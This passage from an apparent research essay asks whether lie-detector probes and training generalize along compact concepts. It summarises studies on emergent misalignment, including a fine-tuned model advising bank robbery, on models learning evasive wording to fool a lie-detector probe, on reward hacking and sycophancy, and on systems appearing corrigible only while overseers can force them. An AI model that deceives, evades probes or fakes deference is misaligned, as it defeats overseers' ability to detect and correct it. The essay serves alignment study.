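Training one probe on many kinds of data is a good answer to these problems, at least for detection. In the example with geography and chemistry, training on both subjects would force both weights to be positive, because both numbers would vary in the training data. Ying and colleagues' joint probe did well on every kind of truth in their data, and Cho and colleagues' joint probes recovered much of the lost performance on datasets left out of training. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent support in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on up to about 153,000 transcripts of 28 kinds, and the probes detected falsehoods in new settings better as the data grew. However, the strongest probes were not single linear directions.

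Joint training does not protect probes against kinds of cases missing from the training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested existing probes on answers in which truth conflicts with obedience. In one test, the model was instructed to answer in square brackets, and the two possible answers to 7 + 6 were "(13)" and "[11]". In Llama-3.3-70B, all but one probe ranked the obedient wrong answers above the disobedient correct ones more often than not. The probe with the most training data, 129,776 responses, had an AUROC of 0.032. The only probe that passed this test scored 0.000 on another.

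Truth and obedience had probably gone together in most of the training data, so the data didn't determine how much weight each should get. When von Klinski and colleagues added questions to the training data for which the instructions demanded a wrong answer, the AUROC on the bracket test rose to 1.000, as expected, since they had designed the new data to fix this failure. More impressively, the new probe also scored 0.976 on answers placed in conversations where the model was playing characters such as a flat-earther. But they expect other confounders remain. In Gemma 4, one of the older probes passed all their tests for known confounders and still scored 0.171 on the role-play answers.

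More data of a familiar kind can't show how a probe will treat an unfamiliar kind, but the operator of a detector could at least use unlabeled activations to spot text on which the probe may be unreliable. In the geography example, activations alone are enough to show that the second number varies 100 times as much in chemistry statements as in the probe's training data. The operator could measure how much of a probe's score on new text comes from combinations of dimensions that barely varied in training, and send the texts with the largest share to a person. A large share wouldn't show whether the probe was wrong, only that its training gave no reason to trust it on that text. An easy first trial would be to test, on Ying and colleagues' data, whether this check flags the flattery cases for a probe trained only on facts.

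## Whether training generalizes better along compact concepts

Probes and steering work on a model as it is, but much of the hope for compact concepts is about training. Developers can't give a model examples of every situation it will meet, so they rely on training to extend the examples in the right way. The argument that compactness helps with this has four steps:

1. Training prefers simple solutions.
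2. If a model already represents a concept compactly, then a solution that uses that concept is simple.
3. Training on examples of the concept will therefore generalize as intended.
4. Truthfulness or deference is therefore a safer target for training than human values as a whole.

Experiments suggest that training often uses concepts a model already has, but that the model can easily learn a different concept from the one the examples were meant to teach.

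### Where the argument comes from

*Hard problem of corrigibility*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, suggests that corrigibility may have a "relatively simple core". An agent with this core would reason as if it were incomplete and an outside force were trying to complete it. Aliens building an AI would also want it to reason this way, even if their other values were nothing like ours. Such an agent might accept shutdown, ask before drastic actions and leave its off switch alone without separate training on each behavior.

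In a more optimistic version of the argument, training would only have to make an assistant roughly corrigible. The assistant could then predict that its overseers want it to be more corrigible, and would help them make it so.

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) makes a similar case for human values. It relies on *natural abstractions*, which are summaries that keep the information relevant to distant things and drop the rest. The concept of a tree leaves out the position of each molecule, which has no noticeable effect far away. Many networks trained without labels have learned a simple internal representation of trees, such as one neuron or direction. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained to predict the world would also represent human values simply. Wentworth has since narrowed the claim to the things people value, and is agnostic about whether the values themselves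 are natural abstractions.

### From bad car advice to bank robbery

The best-studied case of narrow training with broad effects is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Most of this misbehaviour disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

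Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers from any subject made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

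The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to see what had changed inside the model. They took the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most, steered with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering with it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering against it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

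Wang and colleagues' explanation of this fits the first two steps of the argument. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate many characters, including villains. Making a villain character more active makes bad car advice more likely, which is the only behavior rewarded in training, but a villain also behaves badly on other subjects. Reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer, also produced broad misalignment. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so the researchers infer that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

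However, the villain persona involves more than one direction. The ten latents were more similar to each other than random latents are, but they had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent did lead to factual errors.

Other studies found similar structure in smaller models. Wang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a direction from the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers in one fine-tuned model, and that removing it from many other misaligned models made them more aligned. This suggests that the models share a direction for misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found persona latents in four open models, and steering with just one latent produced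 misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these latents, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three separately fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model. Of the five attention heads that contributed most to the misalignment direction, three were in the same places in every version.

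### Was the broad lesson the easier one?

These studies mostly look at models after bad training, but Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B before any such training. The model processed the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious, so any differences in activations had to come from the description. For each of four subjects, including code, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference. The resulting subspaces had an overlap of 0.51 between subjects, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

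The overlap is 657 times chance, but this is weak evidence for a special persona representation. Any contrast that means about the same thing in every subject will produce a large overlap, and the contrast between formal and casual style produced an even larger overlap (0.80).

Nadaf's interventions are more convincing. Narrow fine-tuning normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, none were. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

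But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. If the persona were just the easier of two solutions, the model should have learned the other one and misbehaved on one subject only. That solution may take much more training, or a model may be unable to give reckless advice at all without the directions that represent recklessness. The experiment therefore shows that the model learned the behaviour through the persona, but not that this happened because the persona was simple.

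In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by varying the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but did less damage elsewhere. They found no strong example. This fits the idea that the broad solution is easier to find, although a search over schedules could have missed narrow ones.

Training can produce narrow solutions when the data make them easy to learn. The LessWrong forum post *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* describes models trained on misaligned chats that began with strange system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). The models then misbehaved mainly in the narrow context of the training data or when the strange prompt was present. The prompt reliably indicated when to misbehave, so fitting the data depended less on learning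 a generally malicious character. The simplest solution therefore depends on the cues in the data as well as the concepts in the model.

When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one, the model became more broadly misaligned. Variety rules out many narrow solutions, so varied good examples may also generalize more broadly.

Nadaf found that the pretraining loss curves about seven times as sharply along the persona directions in the model's weights as along random directions. If the persona were also "simple" in the sense that the model could move towards it without losing what it learned in pretraining, the loss should be flat along those directions. Flatness therefore doesn't explain why the persona is easy to adopt.

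The size of the whole effect is also disputed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, largely because the datasets differed in response length. When the researchers equalized the lengths, they could misalign and realign models repeatedly, and saw only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that misalignment rates change substantially when different judges or thresholds score the same answers. In Nadaf's own runs, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version, the reverse of the original finding. The intervention results are less vulnerable to this problem, because a fall from 27.7% to zero under one judge is too large for the choice of threshold to explain.

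### Learning a neighbour of the target

Emergent misalignment supports the idea that training uses existing concepts, but it also counts against the claim that examples will generalize as intended. Examples of bad car advice are consistent with "give bad advice about cars", "give false answers" and "act like a villain". The examples don't mention robbing banks, yet training on them made the model act much more like a villain.

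Training for truthfulness would face the same problem with less obvious alternatives, such as "say what the user expects" or "say what the person grading the answer believes". These rules usually give the same answer as telling the truth, so most examples don't distinguish them from truthfulness. They give a different answer in the cases where truthfulness matters most, such as when the user is wrong. Lie detectors have already failed in this way on cases where truth conflicts with obedience.

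A simple model shows how much compactness can help. Suppose training picks whichever concept $c$ gives the shortest description of the labels:

$$\text{length}(c) = K(c) + n\,H(e_c) .$$

$K(c)$ is the number of bits needed to specify the concept, given what the model already represents. There are $n$ labels, the concept gets a share $e_c$ of them wrong, and $H(e_c)$ is the average number of bits per label needed to record the errors. Now suppose the graders share a misconception that makes 5% of their labels wrong. Truth disagrees with those labels, while "what the grader believes" fits them all. $H(0.05)$ is about 0.29 bits, so the comparison depends on the number of labels:

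| Number of labels | How much simpler truth must be to win |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29 bits |
| 1,000 | 290 bits |
| 10,000 | 2,900 bits |

Compactness gives truth a fixed advantage over the concept of what graders would say, but truth's total penalty for disagreeing with the graders' mistakes grows as labels are added. This rule shows why a compact target isn't enough when labels are systematically wrong, though real training need not follow it. Random mistakes would do less harm, because both concepts would mispredict them equally often.

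*Alignment By Default* describes the same danger. The labels must be good enough to pick out human values but too noisy for the system to learn the process that produced them. Wentworth says it may be impossible to meet both conditions, and puts the chance of success at 10 to 20% even if the model represents human values simply.

Attempts to reverse emergent misalignment show that a repair can also generalize in an unintended way. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using a similar amount of correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. But by the end of training, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. The health advice had restored good behaviour in general but had not fully removed the original fault, which a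 test of general behaviour would not have revealed.

### Training with a lie detector

If a model represents lying compactly, a developer could use a probe to decide which answers to reward. But the model might learn to pass the probe instead of being honest. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this with 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one question, a company's finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant's instructions mention that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer denies it.

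The researchers trained a linear probe on 5% of the data, using activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie the probe caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2. Missed lies scored higher than truthful answers to represent human graders who prefer a pleasing lie when they don't notice it.

Cundy and Gleave compared two ways of training on these labels. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a second model trained on the labels scores each one. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), the model learns from fixed pairs of answers.

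| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The second row is surprising, because the average lie did not pay. If the probe catches a share $t$ of lies, the average lie earns

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t ,$$

which is more than the 1 point for the truth only if $t$ is below one third. At 57%, the average lie earns 0.29 points. But reinforcement learning doesn't have to settle for average lies. The model tries many answers, and training reinforces whichever kinds get through. With DPO, the model can't experiment in this way, and it stayed mostly honest at every realistic level of probe accuracy.

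A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model also kept the model honest during reinforcement learning, even when the probe detected only about 70% of lies. With a very weak penalty, the model used one template for every answer, beginning "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest".

The probe read the original model's activations, not those of the model in training, so the trained model could evade it only by changing the text. It did this by finding wording that the probe classified as honest. Producing such wording is similar to being honest, but the reward favoured the wording whenever the two differed. Cundy and Gleave found, however, that the probe still scored many of the evasive lies as more deceptive than truthful answers. A stricter threshold would have caught those lies but raised more false alarms.

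### Training on the direction itself

A developer can also put a concept's direction into the training objective, which avoids relying on examples to pick out the concept. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, add a penalty $\omega$ to the ordinary training loss $R$:

$$L(\theta) = R(\theta) + \lambda\,\omega(\theta) ,$$

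where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They use two kinds of penalty. One is for *expression*, or how strongly an unwanted concept appears in the model's outputs or activations. The other is for *reliance*, or how much a decision would change if the concept changed. A model that refuses harmful requests has to rely on a representation of harm, but shouldn't express harm in its answers. A model that grades answers may represent whether an answer agrees with the user, but shouldn't prefer the answer for that reason.

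Fel and colleagues tested the reliance penalty on preference data that made models sycophantic, although no single example caused the sycophancy. Methods that changed only the data or the loss did not prevent it. The reliance penalty reduced it in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, without changing the data or harming general abilities. An expression penalty suppressed reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task as intended, and the effect extended to another task. These results are the most direct signs so far that a direction for a concept can help training, though they don't show that more compact concepts work better.

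Penalizing a direction can also change how the model represents the concept. The concept can move to another direction, disappear from the layer, or remain in a form that no linear probe can read. For example, suppose two numbers in the activation are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when a request is harmful, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is harmless. Both classes average (0, 0), so by the theorem behind LEACE, no linear probe can beat a constant guess. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, so later layers could still use the information.

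In most of Fel and colleagues' runs, a newly trained linear probe could still find the concept. The original probe also remained mostly reliable when training used its score only to decide which answers to encourage. It became much less reliable when training could also lower the score by changing the activations directly, even in runs where reward hacking stopped.

Fel and colleagues trained a model to give fewer harmful answers, using a difference-in-means direction from a frozen copy of the starting model. The resulting model was less harmful, at the same level of usefulness, than one trained with probes that were updated during training, and it was easier to monitor afterwards. Cundy and Gleave's probe also read the original model, so freezing a probe doesn't prevent a model from evading it through wording. Developers would need to check the answers as well as the activations.

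### What makes a representation strong

How strongly a model represents a concept can depend on when and how easily it learned the concept, rather than on how important the concept is. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, to report two features:

$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W+X+Y+Z) \bmod 2 .$$

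*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that learned an easy feature and a hard one perfectly and used each for one output. The easy feature copies one input, and the hard one is 1 if the sum of four other inputs is odd. The easy feature explained more than half of the variance in the last layer before the outputs, while the hard one explained only about 5%. The main principal components showed only the easy feature.

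Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Features that were rare in the data also accounted for less variance than common ones, even when the network computed both perfectly. A similar pattern appeared in transformers, but not in every network. One common image-model design represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

These results make it risky to judge concepts by how prominent their representations are. A faint representation can still affect the output, since steering along the hard feature's direction flipped that feature's output without affecting the easy one's. Prominence may also just reflect how early a representation formed. For example, the component that moral foundations share in OLMo may be prominent partly because it formed early in training.

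A complex concept can have a compact representation. The last layer has a linear readout for each feature, so a single direction is enough to detect the hard feature, even though computing it takes several steps. This is less of a problem for the argument about training, which only requires that the model has already computed the feature. Once it has, a new behaviour can easily use the result.

The greater problem is that some concepts close to the target may be represented more strongly than the target itself. A few words often show whether an answer agrees with the user, while checking whether it is true can take knowledge and calculation. If language models behave like these small networks, they would learn agreement earlier than truth and represent it more strongly. A preference for easily available concepts would then favour agreement over truth whenever the training data don't separate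 the two.

### Human values as a rival target

Even if training generalized well along compact concepts, truthfulness and deference would not necessarily be safer targets than human values. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argues that any model that predicts the world well enough must contain a model of human values, because it has to predict people. The difficulty is in specifying where in the model those values are represented. If the model represents "what people value" compactly, training only has to target that representation, and it matters much less how many values people have. Results on moral foundations and Schwartz's values don't settle whether models have such a representation, because researchers tested the values one by one or against each other. A model could use many directions for particular values and still have one for whatever a given person would approve of.

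Lasting deference may also be harder to train than lasting truthfulness. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that corrigibility is "anti-natural" because the thinking that solves hard problems also finds ways around a programmer's constraints. On this view, a model could represent deference along one direction and still be hard to train into lasting deference, because the skills it needs for its tasks would keep undermining that training. Nobody seems to have tested this by training models on the same number of examples of deference, truthfulness and broader human values, then comparing their behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

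The best reason to prefer deference may not depend on compactness. If training for human values goes slightly wrong, a powerful system might resist correction, whereas a system that has learned to accept correction gives its developers another chance. But they get that chance only if the system has learned deference itself rather than something similar, such as deferring only while its overseers could force it to.

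According to the Arbital article, people probably couldn't test for this well enough. A system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in unforeseen ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent. The article therefore recommends specific safeguards, such as a reliable suspend button and conservative planning, with a general tendency towards corrigibility as a backup.
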